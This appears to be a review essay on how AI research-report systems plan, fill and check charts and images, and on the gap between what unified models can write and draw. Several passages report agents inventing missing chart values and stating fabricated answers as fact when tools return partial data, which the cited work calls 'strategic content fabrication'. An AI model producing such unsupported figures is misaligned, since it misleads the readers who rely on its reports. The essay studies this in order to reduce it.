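Judge models can agree with one another and still disagree with people. Lyu, Yao and colleagues found this in *Whose Values Are Generated?* (November 2026), a study of cultural values in generated images. They used 60 pairs of images, each made from one prompt by two different generators. Three people and three judge models said which image expressed a value, such as individualism, more strongly, or whether the two were about the same. The judge models saw each pair in both orders, and an answer counted only if it was the same both times.

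| Comparison | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Between judge models | 74% | 0.55 |
| Between people | 54% | 0.30 |
| Best judge model and human majority | 50% | 0.30 |
| Judge majority and human majority | 38% | 0.15 |

Most of the disagreement was about ties. The human majority rated 30 pairs about the same, while the judge majority did so for only five. The published figures imply that the judges agreed with the human majority on only one of those 30 ties. When the human majority chose an image, the judges chose the same one in 22 of 30 cases.

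The judges did better when they only had to decide whether an image expressed a value at all. On 60 images, their majority agreed with the human majority on 84% of these decisions, with a kappa of 0.65. They rarely reported a value where people didn't, but they missed about a third of the cases where people did.

Cultural values are more abstract than the numbers in a chart, so these percentages don't carry over to factual support. But TVIR-Bench shows a similar pattern. Two judge models agreed on 86.1% of pairs, more often than the evaluator agreed with people or people agreed with one another. Some of this agreement arises because both judges used the same scoring formulas and some scores, such as image sharpness, don't depend on the judge model.

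### Novices and clear-looking charts

Ordinary readers don't have a list of criteria, and they may have asked for the chart themselves. *Vibe Visualizing* (Lee, Ward and colleagues, 2026) studied 20 people with no training in data visualization as they made charts with ChatGPT. Each person completed three tasks with data about films or cars, such as showing a film investor which genres perform best. Three researchers with experience in visualization design then examined the 60 conversations and 178 charts.

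The researchers recorded misinterpretations by ChatGPT for 33 of the charts. In one case, it drew conclusions about film budgets from a chart that showed only the return on investment. The category also includes correct conclusions that were hard to see in a cluttered chart. They also judged 22 charts unusable and another 20 less usable. ChatGPT didn't identify any of these 42 as faulty, although it suggested an optional improvement for 30 of them.

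Participants wrote three to five insights for each task, and 11 were factually wrong. Ten of the 11 came from charts with design flaws, and none came from ChatGPT's text. This is limited evidence that the flaws caused the errors, because flaws were common, averaging almost two per chart. The error rate was also low, at most about 6%, since the 60 tasks produced at least 180 insights. The study had no comparison group, so it doesn't show whether participants would have made fewer mistakes with ordinary chart software.

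Lee and colleagues found only three attempts to verify the data or calculations in 60 sessions. On average, participants rated their confidence in the results at 3.7 out of 5 and their satisfaction at 3.9. Many trusted ChatGPT because it had followed their instructions or because the charts looked clear. One participant called a chart "very understandable, clear and easy to understand", but that participant's charts averaged 2.4 design flaws.

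People can also miss an important choice about how the data in a clear chart was calculated. Two participants got nearly identical line charts of film budgets and earnings, but the trends ran in opposite directions because one chart showed the average for each year and the other showed the total. Both could be correct, and someone who saw only one would have no reason to suspect that another calculation reversed the trend.

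### Photographs that prove nothing

A picture can make a claim seem truer without providing any evidence for it. Psychologists call this effect *truthiness*. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* describes an experiment in which Newman and colleagues asked people to judge whether trivia statements were true, such as that macadamia nuts belong to the same evolutionary family as peaches. Some statements came with a photograph of their subject, such as macadamia nuts, that gave no clue to the answer. People were more likely to judge a statement true when it came with a photograph.

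Other researchers have replicated the effect several times, which is good evidence that it exists, but not that it is large or that every kind of picture produces it. For example, one study found that brain images made the reasoning in neuroscience articles seem sounder, but a large replication found little or no persuasive effect. Another study found that graphs made medical information more persuasive.

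The wind-farm picture resembles the photograph of macadamia nuts because it shows the subject of the paragraph without supporting the 40% figure. If truthiness also occurs with research reports, the picture could make readers more likely to believe that figure. But the effect may be unusually strong for trivia, because people often don't know the answer and have little other information to help them judge. A report also gives them an argument, numbers and perhaps sources. A direct test would show people the same report, including some false claims, with and without the picture and ask them whether each claim is true.

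## Why charts are planned before their evidence exists

Many invented values appear in charts because the system plans the chart before it searches for the data. The *chart plan* specifies what the chart will measure and compare, and which places and years it will cover. Yue and colleagues call this plan a visual frame and argue that systems fix it too early and then can't adapt it to the data they find.

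Planning can improve a report, though. *Multimodal DeepResearcher* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested the report-writing system of the same name without its planning stage, and the resulting reports lost to those of the complete system on 17 of 20 topics.

### From outline to finished chart

A typical system works in five steps:

1. It searches the web broadly and writes an outline.
2. It makes a chart plan for each section that could use a chart.
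3. It searches for the data that the plan requires.
4. A language model writes plotting code, and a program runs it.
5. Another model checks the result.

Multimodal DeepResearcher has no separate search for chart data. After some general research, a language model writes the whole report with a detailed description in place of each chart, covering its layout, scales, data and marks. The model therefore produces the chart values in the same pass as the prose. The system then turns each description into code, and a critic model can trigger up to three rounds of corrections. The critic works from a screenshot, so it can catch overlapping labels but cannot check the numbers against evidence. In one failure that Yang and colleagues published, a map showed regions in red for which there was too little data.

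*CogGen* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a shorter description that gives a chart's title, type, axes, source and purpose, and leaves the design to another agent. The system can also revise its outline during writing, and changed each section's plan 2.39 times on average. But when the researchers examined the cases in which later findings had changed the outline, they found only structural improvements, such as removing repetition between sections. So a system can revise its plans often without fitting any chart to the available data.

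CogGen's last step is an audit that compares the plotted points with the evidence it has collected. Tian and colleagues report that this lowered the rate of chart hallucination from 67% to 28%, compared with 60% for Multimodal DeepResearcher's format. Yet the value audit by Yue and colleagues confirmed only 9.3% of CogGen's values. These results are hard to reconcile, but the two audits checked against different evidence. CogGen's used its own collection, which includes summaries written by a language model, while the outside audit looked for published sources. The topics and search tools also differed.

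### A plan with 38 missing values

Suppose a report has to answer the question "Is wind power growing across the region?" The system plans a line chart of wind's share of electricity in five countries from 2016 to 2025, which requires 50 values. It then finds figures for only three of the countries, and only from 2022 to 2025, so it has 12 of the 50 values.

A careful analyst would probably draw a smaller chart with three countries and four years, or look for a regional total that goes back further. A system with a fixed plan can only leave most of the chart empty, drop it, or fill the gaps. Filling them is easy because the plotting code only needs ten numbers per line and runs the same whether they came from a source or from the language model. If one country's share rose from 20% in 2022 to 26% in 2025, a line that starts at an invented 8% in 2016 looks natural. A critic that judges only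 appearance may score it higher than a chart with gaps.

Research on other tasks suggests that partial data can be riskier than no data. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave four agents 30 tasks involving files, databases and web requests, and deliberately made some of the tools fail. When a tool returned only part of the data but reported success, 38.3% of runs ended with a wrong or unsupported answer stated as fact. When the operating system refused access to a file, 15.3% of runs ended that way, and in 78.1% the agent reported the problem or gave no result. Rates also varied by model, but even DeepSeek-V4, which fabricated least overall (5.5% of runs), did so in 27.2% of runs with partial data.

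This study is indirect evidence about charts. Its agents often had no sign that anything was missing, whereas a system with a chart plan could count the 38 gaps. A fabricated answer in the study could also consist of real numbers, as when an agent added up only half of the rows and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750.

*How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) lists "strategic content fabrication" as a type of failure, meaning plausible but unfounded data, methods or case narratives that make a report look rigorous. A half-filled chart plan could lead to the same result without the motive that "strategic" suggests.

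### What checking can and can't repair

Yue and colleagues tested whether a check at the end would solve the problem. They built a pipeline with fixed chart plans and a checker modelled on CogGen's, then sampled 20 of the pipeline's reports. The checker could correct a value if the right one was already in the evidence, but it couldn't search again or change the plan. It raised the share of supported values from 11.1% to 19.2%. Here "supported" means only that the evidence assigned to the chart contained the value.

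In the wind example, such a checker could correct a mistake in any of the 12 known values, but it could only flag the other 38.

The researchers then simulated a perfect filter, which kept a chart only if it could trace every value to the evidence. This removed all the unsupported values but cut the average number of charts per report from 6.00 to 1.45. A judge model's rating of how well the visuals were integrated fell from 2.82 to 1.73 out of 5. Its rating of the whole report fell much less, from 3.09 to 2.91, so an editor who needs accurate charts might well accept the loss.

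The charts that passed the filter were probably smaller than average. The filter kept about 24% of the charts, but if it ran on the same charts as the checker, those charts contained at most 19% of the plotted values. This is what one would expect if charts planned with fewer values are easier to fill.

### Changing the plan to fit the data

FECA keeps the question behind each chart but allows the chart plan to change:

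1. **Set the questions.** FECA collects general sources, writes an outline, and identifies the questions that a chart could help answer. Each question gets a first chart plan.
2. **Search for data.** It looks for figures that fit the plan and copies them from their sources unchanged.
3. **Compare.** A language model checks separately whether the data cover the planned measure, the planned comparison, and the planned places and years. It accepts the plan only if they cover all three.
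4. **Revise or drop.** If they don't, the model changes the plan to suit the data while keeping the question, and the search starts again. A record of failed plans stops it from proposing the same one twice. FECA drops the chart if no new plan is possible or if four rounds pass without success.
5. **Draw.** Only accepted plans become charts. The drawing agents can choose the chart type and repair the code, but they can't change the data.
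6. **Rewrite the outline.** The system adjusts the claims in each section to match the data it found, then writes the report.

In the first round for the wind chart, the 12 values would be found and the plan rejected. The plan proposed in the second round could cover three countries over four years, which the data fully support.

Only 24.5% of the initial plans were accepted in the first round, and another 54.1% after at least one revision. FECA dropped the remaining 21.4%, so about three-quarters of the first plans didn't fit the data the system found for them. A pipeline with fixed plans would have had to draw those charts with gaps, fill the gaps or drop the charts.

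To find out which parts of the method matter, the researchers compared it with two simpler versions. One searched only once and never revised a plan. The other could search repeatedly, but always for the same plan.

| Version | Charts per report | Verified-correct rate | Overall report quality (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One search, fixed plan | 3.16 | 77.66% | 3.70 |
| Repeated searches, fixed plan | 4.46 | 70.26% | 3.82 |
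| Repeated searches, revised plan (FECA) | 8.63 | 86.08% | 3.89 |

Even the simplest version of FECA had a higher verified-correct rate than any rival system in the audit, the best of which reached 63.2%. Much of its advantage in accuracy therefore seems to come from copying values directly and refusing to draw a chart until the data fit. Revision adds another 8 points, but its larger effect is to almost triple the number of charts.

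The extra rounds cost less than one might expect. With a limit of one round, a report took 812,000 tokens, and with four it took 1,279,000, an increase of 57.5%. The second round was the most productive, doubling the number of charts for 234,000 more tokens. The third and fourth added 1.31 and 1.00 charts, while overall report quality hardly improved after the second. Someone who wants a few reliable charts could therefore stop after two rounds. (Tian and colleagues report about 5 million tokens and $4.80 for a CogGen report, but their system reads and summarizes full web pages, so the totals aren't directly comparable.)

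#### Why more searching lowered accuracy

Repeated searching under a fixed plan reduced the verified-correct rate by 7 points. Yue and colleagues suggest this is because more searching finds more data to plot but doesn't resolve the mismatch between the data and the plan.

If the extra searches left the original 3.16 charts unchanged, and charts in every version had about the same number of values, then only about 52% of the values in the 1.30 additional charts were verified. Plans with readily available data succeed on the first search, so those that succeed later are probably harder to support. On the same assumptions, about 91% of the values in FECA's additional charts were verified, perhaps because FECA had redesigned many of those charts around data it already had.

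Repeated attempts also give the comparison step more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly accepts an unsuitable plan 10% of the time, and its errors are independent, such a plan has a 34% chance of being accepted within four rounds. Revision would reduce this risk by replacing unsuitable plans with better ones. The experiment doesn't show how much each explanation contributes.

#### Does revision favour what is easy to find?

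Yue and colleagues know that available sources can bias an analysis, so FECA sets its questions before it looks for chart data. But the scope can change even if the question stays the same, and the scope can determine the answer.

In the wind example, the three countries with published figures may also be the ones that have invested most in wind. The share may have grown steadily from 2022 to 2025 after falling for several years. The smaller chart could therefore mislead readers about whether wind power is growing across the region, even though every value in it is correct.

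The last step makes such a bias harder to notice. FECA rewrites the section's claims to match the data, so the finished report may discuss only three countries. The text and chart would then agree, and readers would not know that the original plan had five.

The published results don't show how serious this is. A judge model gave FECA 3.94 out of 5 for coverage and depth, close to the best score of 4.04, but that score covers the whole report and doesn't track which countries or years were dropped from its charts. A better test would compare the first chart plans with the final ones and check whether the omitted data would have changed the conclusion. A system could at least add a note under the chart, such as "The search found no figures for two of the five countries or for years before 2022."

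The accuracy of the revised plans also depends on a language model's judgement, and Yue and colleagues acknowledge that unsupported numbers can remain. They add that the method may work less well when sources are scarce or contradict one another.

### Reusing figures from the sources

A system can avoid some of these problems by reusing a figure from its sources instead of drawing a new chart. *ViDR* (Shi, Jia and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that searches its sources for suitable figures and draws its own charts only when these fall short.

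ViDR searches in up to five rounds. After each round, it links the claims in its outline to the findings that support them and labels unsupported parts as gaps, which guide the next round. It also collects images from the pages it reads. It filters out logos and advertisements, ranks the rest by relevance, and keeps up to 15, each with a note on what it shows and which claim it supports. The model then writes one section at a time, using only the evidence and images assigned to that section. If a gap remains, its instructions are to write cautiously rather than fill it with unsupported claims.

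These gap labels address the bias problem more directly than FECA does, because they keep a record of the missing evidence until the model writes the section. However, ViDR removes the labels from the outline that readers see, so readers learn about a gap only if the text mentions it.

ViDR tries to keep placeholder data out of its own charts by rejecting any that contain phrases such as "sample data" or the names of more than four months, since these often come from a template. This rule would catch the invented monthly chart of wind power, but it would also reject one with real data.

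To test the system, Shi and colleagues created MMR Bench+, a benchmark of 160 research questions in English and Chinese. GPT-5.2 scores each report from 1 to 5 on five measures. The table averages the scores for the three measures that mainly concern the text (informativeness, coherence and verifiability).

| System | Text measures | Visualization quality | Source-figure integration | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
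| ViDR with GPT-5.2 | 4.06 | 3.85 | 3.66 | 3.94 |
| ViDR with Gemini 3 Flash | 3.76 | 3.97 | 3.42 | 3.74 |
| Multimodal DeepResearcher with GPT-5.2 | 3.45 | 3.62 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 3.79 | 1.71 | 1.00 | 2.82 |

Part of ViDR's lead comes from the scoring rules. A report without figures from its sources always gets 1 for source-figure integration, and most of the rival systems rarely include any. Without that measure, ViDR's lead over Multimodal DeepResearcher when both use the same model shrinks from 0.94 points to about 0.51. GPT-5.2 also scored reports it had helped write, although ViDR still outscored every rival when it used Gemini.

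An ablation gives better evidence that careful selection matters. When the researchers replaced the image filters with selection based on brief text information about each image, source-figure integration fell from 3.66 to 3.16, while visualization quality stayed the same. The replacement images therefore looked as good but supported the text less well.

Three people reviewed a sample of the judge's scores. For source-figure integration, they found 60% reasonable, 29% partly reasonable and 10% unreasonable. They could see each score and the judge's explanation before deciding, which probably made them more likely to agree with the judge.

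Reusing a figure preserves its original values and labels, but it works only if someone has already published a figure that shows what the report needs. In the wind example, ViDR might find separate charts for the three countries that cover different years and use different definitions. It would still need to draw the comparison chart itself. Shi and colleagues didn't audit the values in the charts ViDR draws.

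### Adding a verifying agent

*Towards Verifiable Multimodal Deep Research* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes PTAH, a system that runs checks throughout the process instead of only at the end. A planner searches for background information and then specifies the text and visuals for each section. Separate research agents collect evidence and images, and a writer assembles the report. A verifier can return the plan to the planner, or a package of evidence to the agent that produced it.

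The researchers ran PTAH on 100 tasks with and without the verifier. Without it, 14 tasks failed during planning and 18 during research, so 68 produced a report. Citation accuracy was 30.3% in those reports, compared with 87.5% when the verifier was included.

The verifier clearly helped, but the comparison doesn't show exactly how. Its feedback also led the agents to search more, averaging 12.8 searches per task instead of 5.1, so some of the improvement may come from having more evidence rather than from rejecting bad claims.

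Citation accuracy is also of little use for judging charts, because it concerns statements in the text. PTAH scored 4.39 out of 5 for image content, compared with 1.97 for LLM-I, an earlier system that combines text and images. But the judge is given only the image and the surrounding text, not the sources. The verifier checks that a planned visual would suit the argument, which doesn't establish that its data exist. The verifier, planner and researchers all use the same language model, so they may also miss the same problems.

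Ordinary code may be better than a language model at verifying numbers. Kaynar and colleagues first asked a model whether an agent's answer was fabricated, but it rejected correct answers almost as often as wrong ones. They then wrote code that searches the tool outputs for an answer's main values and recalculates totals where possible. Together with a model that supervised the agent's steps, this code reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8% of runs and raised correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3%. A similar check would suit charts drawn with code, since a program can read every plotted value exactly. It would have to be stricter, though, because the existing code rejects an answer only if none of its main values appears in the outputs, so a chart with 12 real values and 38 invented ones would pass.

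### Collecting the data before drawing

Ma and colleagues designed TVIR-Agent to check that its data are authentic and its sources agree before it writes plotting code. This is safer than drawing first, but a planner still lists each section's charts before the system searches for their data.

The share of planned charts that the system finished depended heavily on the language model. With GLM-4.7, it planned an average of 8.66 charts per report but produced only 3.33, or 38%. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet, it completed 95%. Ma and colleagues think that GLM-4.7 used too many of its limited steps on searching. The GLM-4.7 reports had better-supported citations in the text, though, scoring 68.6 out of 100 compared with 51.2 for the Claude version.

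GLM-4.7's remaining charts and Claude's scored almost the same on chart-source consistency (77.4 and 77.6). If GLM-4.7 had abandoned charts mainly because their data were weak, its remaining charts would probably have scored higher than Claude's. The similar scores fit the explanation that GLM-4.7 ran out of steps, although the measure counts only contradictions.

Claude's 95% is also hard to interpret. Experts had checked in advance that the visuals required by the benchmark could be obtained, which makes a fixed plan much more likely to succeed than on an open-ended topic. When Yue and colleagues ran TVIR-Agent on open-ended topics with GPT-4.1, they could verify only 37% of its plotted values. A high completion rate can mean that a system is good at finding data, or that it draws the chart even when the data are incomplete, and we can't tell which without auditing the values.

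## How meaning is lost between writing and drawing

A male fiddler crab has one small claw and one enormous one. In the FactVerse tests, a system wrote this correctly and then drew a crab with matching claws. Unlike a system that fills in data missing from a chart plan, this one already had the correct information but lost it between writing the sentence and drawing the picture.

A composite system can lose a fact when it rewrites the fact as a prompt or when the image generator doesn't follow that prompt. A unified model can skip the prompt, but information it can express in words may still not reach the part of the network that draws the image.

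### From the sentence to the prompt

Suppose the text reads "The male waves one oversized claw to attract females." The language model might turn this into any of three prompts:

- "A male fiddler crab on a mudflat, wildlife photograph" leaves out the claws.
- "A fiddler crab waving its large claw" leaves out the small claw, so a crab with two large claws would fit.
- "A fiddler crab with a right claw as big as its body and a tiny left claw" keeps the whole fact.

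A prompt that only names a male fiddler crab still implies that its claws should be uneven. *FAGER* (2026), which presents a method for checking and revising generated images, treats such implied properties as facts that the image must show correctly, much as KnowVis does.

If the prompt doesn't specify the size of the claws, a picture of the whole crab must still show each claw at some size. The generator probably follows what was common in its training images, and most crabs have roughly matching claws. This would explain why the mistake looks so natural, but it is an inference from how generators learn. To test it directly, researchers could train several generators on image collections that vary in their share of crabs with mismatched claws, then give them all the shortest prompt.

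The rewritten prompts in KnowVis suggest that the most detailed crab prompt would help but wouldn't guarantee a correct crab. *GIR-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for images that require reasoning, proposes that detailed constraints are often "diluted or lost" before the model generates pixels. This is the researchers' interpretation of their results, and it doesn't show at which step a particular constraint is lost.

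The best evidence on where meaning is lost between writing and drawing comes from a study of a different task, *Can Image Generation Help Visual Reasoning?* (Yu, Jing and colleagues, November 2026). The researchers gave vision-language models questions about pictures. The model first wrote a one- or two-sentence hint describing an extra image that would help. A generator drew that image, and the model answered using both pictures.

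The researchers examined 10 to 20 failures from each benchmark they sampled. They traced 66% to a bad hint, 28% to a faulty image and 6% to the final answer. The balance depended on the task. For charts and small objects, the hint often identified the right detail, but the generator failed to preserve it. For spatial and mathematical questions, the hint often specified a generic crop or zoom that missed the necessary information.

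These percentages don't carry over to illustrated reports. The samples were small, and deciding which picture would help solve a puzzle is harder than repeating a fact about claws. But the researchers also ran experiments that changed one part of the process at a time:

- **A better hint.** On one set of spatial questions, Qwen3-VL 8B scored 42.1% without an extra image and 37.8% with an image based on its own hint. When the researchers supplied a fixed instruction suited to the task, it scored 44.3%.
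- **The same hint, with and without the image.** On VSTAR, a benchmark about small objects in detailed photographs, the model scored 60.2% when it saw only its hint and 49.7% when it also saw the generated image. A second copy of the original photograph, in place of the generated image, gave 58.6%.
- **The same request, without redrawing.** For 43 VSTAR questions, the hint asked for a crop or zoom. Cutting the region out of the original photograph gave 72.1%, compared with 51.2% when a generator drew the close-up.

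The second comparison is the clearest because the question and hint stayed the same, so the generated image must have caused the drop of about 10 points (95% confidence interval 4.7 to 16.8). It introduced 28 errors and corrected eight. The crop test has a wide interval, from 5 to 37 points, but it suggests that if a report already has a good photograph of a fiddler crab, enlarging it is safer than asking a generator for a close-up, because the generator may draw new claws.

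### What a unified model can say and draw

A unified model could in principle use the same knowledge to write and to draw. To test this, *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, February 2026) introduced GapEval, a benchmark of 646 questions that a model can answer in text or with an image. One version of a question might be "Who is he?" and the other a request for an image of him.

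The questions cover world knowledge, numbers, instructions and reasoning. A world-knowledge item might ask for a photo of the author of *One Hundred Years of Solitude* without naming Gabriel García Márquez, so the model has to identify him before drawing him. GPT-5 mini marks each answer right or wrong against a reference. On 200 samples, its marks matched human judgments 92% of the time.

The table shows five of the eleven unified models in the published results. The first three columns of numbers cover only world knowledge, while the gap score covers all four categories.

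| Model | Correct in text | Correct in image | Correct in both | Gap score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1 | 95.9% | 68.0% | 66.7% | 50.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 94.6% | 62.6% | 59.2% | 62.9 |
| UniWorld-V1 | 93.3% | 92.7% | 87.8% | 63.5 |
| Bagel | 88.2% | 58.5% | 52.2% | 71.5 |
| OmniGen2 | 86.2% | 35.5% | 29.9% | 89.5 |

GPT-Image-1 answered about 29% of the world-knowledge questions correctly only in text and about 1% correctly only as an image. The crab would belong to the 29%. (In its examples, the paper pairs GPT-Image-1's pictures with text from GPT-5 mini, so for OpenAI the gap may partly lie between two models.)

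UniWorld-V1 did almost equally well on world knowledge in text and in images, so a large gap between the two isn't inevitable. Wang and colleagues take the result as a sign of good design or training, though they didn't test which. On reasoning questions, however, the model scored 36.8% in text and only 1.4% in images.

On some tasks, models do better in images than in text. Bagel followed editing instructions correctly in 75.7% of its images but described the required result correctly in only 59.2% of its text answers. Questions about numbers were hard in both forms. A typical one shows three ducks and two birds and asks the model to swap the numbers. No unified model got more than 25% right in text or more than about 15% right in images. In these questions, a wrong drawing may therefore come from miscounting the original picture.

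#### What the gap score measures

The gap score comes from item response theory, a method for separating the ability of a test-taker from the difficulty of a question. Each model gets one ability for text, $\theta^{\text{text}}$, and another for images, $\theta^{\text{image}}$. The probability of success in form $T$ is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma(\theta^{T} - \beta_{T})$$

where $\beta_T$ is the difficulty of that form and $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function as in the Congruency Score. The fitting procedure also encourages a model's abilities in the two forms to be consistent. The researchers then convert the gap to a scale from 0 to 100.

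A high gap score doesn't show whether a model did better in text or in images, and it can be hard to reconcile with the raw results. On the number questions, Emu3.5 scored 3% in text and 0% in images, but its gap score was 93. On world knowledge, GPT-Image-1's text and image scores differed by 28 points, and its gap score was only 44. The separate accuracies are more useful for deciding whether to trust a model's pictures.

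Even those accuracies combine two kinds of failure. A model may draw an unrecognizable man because it failed to identify the novel's author or because it can't draw his likeness. Asking for the same portrait by name would help separate the two.

#### Teaching only one side

Fine-tuning, or training a finished model a little further, gives more direct evidence that the two abilities are separate. Wang and colleagues taught Show-o, OmniGen2 and Bagel roughly 100 new or altered associations, such as calling a microwave oven a rice cooker. They trained the models on either text answers or images, then tested both.

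Training Bagel and OmniGen2 on altered associations through text raised their text scores to 0.62 and 0.56 but left their drawings almost unchanged. Training Show-o to draw the altered associations raised its image score to 0.89 but had little effect on its text. When the researchers added associations that the models had previously got wrong, slightly more learning carried over between text and drawing, though still not much.

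A developer who corrected a model's written facts about crabs would therefore need to check its drawings separately. The test was small, with only a fifth of the associations held back, and a short round of fine-tuning may not behave like the original training on billions of examples. But because the researchers chose whether to train writing or drawing, the experiment shows that learning in one can fail to carry over to the other, which a benchmark score alone can't show.

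### Posters that a model can draw but not describe

A model can also fail to describe in words what it can draw accurately. In *Modal Aphasia* (2025), Aerni, Swanson and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5 to draw nine well-known film posters from memory and, in separate conversations, to describe them. They gave it only the titles and turned off web search. The descriptions failed about 45% of the requirements in a checklist, and the drawings failed about 6%.

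In the original poster for the second Harry Potter film, Harry holds a sword. The drawing closely matched the poster, but the description gave him a lit wand and added Professor Dumbledore, Professor Snape and an elf in the background. About three-quarters of the errors in the descriptions were wrong or invented details rather than omissions, although the instructions had put accuracy ahead of completeness.

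The sevenfold figure may be somewhat too high. To score invented characters, the researchers collected the ones they found in the outputs and added "this character is not present" to the checklist. All of these characters came from the descriptions, so the text was almost certain to fail those items. But smaller mistakes about details were also about five times as common in the text, so invented characters don't explain the whole difference.

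The poster result covers only one product because Aerni and colleagues left out Gemini and Grok, which couldn't reproduce the posters accurately. It also covers only one type of image, which was probably common in the product's training data.

Researchers ran controlled experiments with two open models, Janus-Pro and Harmon. They invented 600 people, gave each a name and a portrait, and trained the models to draw the portrait from the name. The training changed only the language part of the network, so a separate image component couldn't have stored what the models learned. Both models drew the right hair, eyes and accessories far more often than they could identify them in text. In multiple-choice questions about the same features, they did barely better than guessing.

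In another test, made-up words stood for shapes, positions, colours and patterns. The models could draw new combinations of these words, so they hadn't just memorized whole pictures. Janus-Pro put shapes in the right position in about 97% of its images, but it did worse than guessing when asked what the position words meant.

These experiments and the microwave test both suggest that what a model learns in one form may not be available in the other. The cause is less certain. Aerni and colleagues suggest that web pages often put a film's title beside its poster but rarely beside a detailed description. A similar imbalance could explain the crab example, if texts about fiddler crabs usually mention the claw while many captioned crab pictures show other species. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

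#### Two attempts to connect the sides

Some unified models have one internal representation of a picture for answering questions and another for generating images. In *What Generation Knows*, Ru, Lian and colleagues (2026) compared the two representations in six models, using 2,084 pairs of pictures that differed in one object, property, count or relation. To avoid measuring only how many pixels had changed, they compared each of these differences with an equally strong but meaningless change in the same area.

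The drawing side reacted more strongly in all 24 combinations of model and type of change, with the smallest advantage for counts. Giving the answering side access to this information improved accuracy by an average of 3.6 to 6.0 percentage points more than ordinary training on the same data. The drawing side can therefore register a difference like an oversized claw when it receives a picture of one, but it may not be able to produce the claw from a sentence.

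Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose in *LatentUMM* that meaning is lost because ordinary training doesn't force the routes into and out of a model's shared internal space to match. Their method trains a model so that an image it generates leads back to roughly the same internal meaning. On WISE, a benchmark of prompts that need world knowledge, this raised Bagel's score from 0.399 to 0.418. Ordinary further training on the same data reached 0.407, so the method accounts for only about 0.011 of the gain. Either mismatched routes are a small part of the problem, or this method corrects little of the mismatch.

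### A different crab in every picture

A guide to fiddler crab behaviour might have four pictures of the same male. In the first, his right claw is huge. If the second shows a huge left claw instead, it could still be a correct picture of a fiddler crab, but it would show a different animal. By the fourth picture, both claws might be the same size.

*Bridging the Consistency Gap* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes such drift to weak memory. A language model can refer back to all the earlier text in a conversation, but many image generators process each request separately. If the second prompt is only "the crab waves at a female", the generator has no record of which claw was large.

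#### A written record

Lin and colleagues add a structured record between the language model and the generator. It lists the objects in the picture, their properties and their relations, along with the overall style. For the crab, it might begin like this:

- Crab: male, right claw oversized, left claw small
- Crab: beside burrow
- Style: watercolour

If the next instruction is to make the crab wave, the system changes only the action and keeps the claws. The generator receives the updated record with each prompt.

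The researchers tested nine combinations of language model and image generator. A judge model scored the consistency of objects, logic and style from 0 to 100, and using the record raised these scores by 7.2 to 10.5 points. Consistency remained poor even with the record. The best combination, Qwen2.5-VL-72B with Flux, improved from 37.7 to 48.2 for objects, from 24.0 to 33.2 for logic and from 37.7 to 46.7 for style.

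Leaving relations out of the record lowered the object score to 36.9, slightly below the score of the system with no record. Leaving out the objects lowered it to 37.6. The gain in object score therefore depended on a fairly complete record.

This is good evidence that extra information about earlier pictures helps, but weaker evidence that the information needs to be structured this way. Lin and colleagues also describe a simpler method, in which the language model writes a new summary of the scene each time. They report that it helps less, but their main results compare the structured record only with systems that have no added memory.

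#### Looking back at earlier pictures

Words may not be enough to fix the exact shape of a claw, so *Loom* (Ye, Liu and Song, 2025) generates images using both the complete text and some of the images it has already made. The system, built on Bagel, writes the text for every step first and then draws the images one at a time.

With $t$ earlier images and room for $K$, it chooses the images numbered

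$$k_i = \left\lfloor \frac{i\,t}{K+1} \right\rfloor, \qquad i = 1, \dots, K$$

where the brackets mean rounding down and the numbering starts at zero. After eight images, a system with room for three would look at the third, fifth and seventh. Ye and colleagues describe the selection as covering both the initial state and recent changes, but in this case it skips the first picture, the one that established which claw is large.

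The table shows the scores out of 5 that GPT-4o gave 20 painting tutorials. Faithfulness here means how well the images preserve the user's reference picture.

| Version | Coherence over time | Faithfulness to reference | Match between text and images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete Loom | 3.15 | 3.85 | 3.15 |
| Without earlier images | 1.45 | 1.25 | 2.05 |
| Without step-by-step text | 2.15 | 2.95 | 2.35 |
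| Original Bagel | 1.25 | 1.15 | Not scored |

Removing the earlier images lowered coherence almost to the level of the original model. This supports the memory explanation more directly than the written record does, because the rest of the method stayed the same. However, the test set is small, and painting tutorials depend unusually heavily on continuity, since each image has to build on the one before it.

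Ye and colleagues also argue that alternating between writing and drawing lets mistakes in early images spread into later text, which is why Loom plans all its text first. The ablation shows that step-by-step text helps, but not that the text has to come first.

#### Training on complete sequences

Another option is to train one model on whole sequences of text and images. *Illuminating Unified Multimodal Model for Free-form Interleaved Text-Image Generation* describes ILLUME-X, which started from Bagel and was trained on open datasets and 100,000 additional sequences. Some of these came from videos, where objects stay consistent from frame to frame.

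ILLUME-X scored 6.26 on ISG-Bench, the same as an agent that combined separate models. The best earlier unified model in the comparison scored 2.96. On the researchers' own measure of consistency across images, ILLUME-X scored 5.62, ahead of Emu3.5 at 4.87 and Gemini 3 Pro at 4.34.

It is hard to tell how much of this comes from joint training, because the older models differ in size, data and design, and the ISG-Bench comparison doesn't include Bagel, the obvious baseline. Training two copies of Bagel on the same material, one on separate text-image pairs and the other on complete sequences, would be a cleaner test.

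### Reasoning in words before drawing

A model could also write out the relevant fact before it draws: "This is a male fiddler crab, so one claw must be much larger than the other." Some models do much better with such reasoning. *ThinkGen* (2025) reports that reasoning raised its system's WISE score from 0.55 to 0.76, a far larger gain than LatentUMM's, although the models differ. On RISEBench, which tests edits that require reasoning, the system's score rose from 3.6 to 13.0.

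Written reasoning helped ILLUME-X slightly, raising its score from 7.12 to 7.28 for visual stories and from 5.69 to 5.91 for how-to guides. These tasks already specify much of what each picture should show, which may leave less for the reasoning to add.

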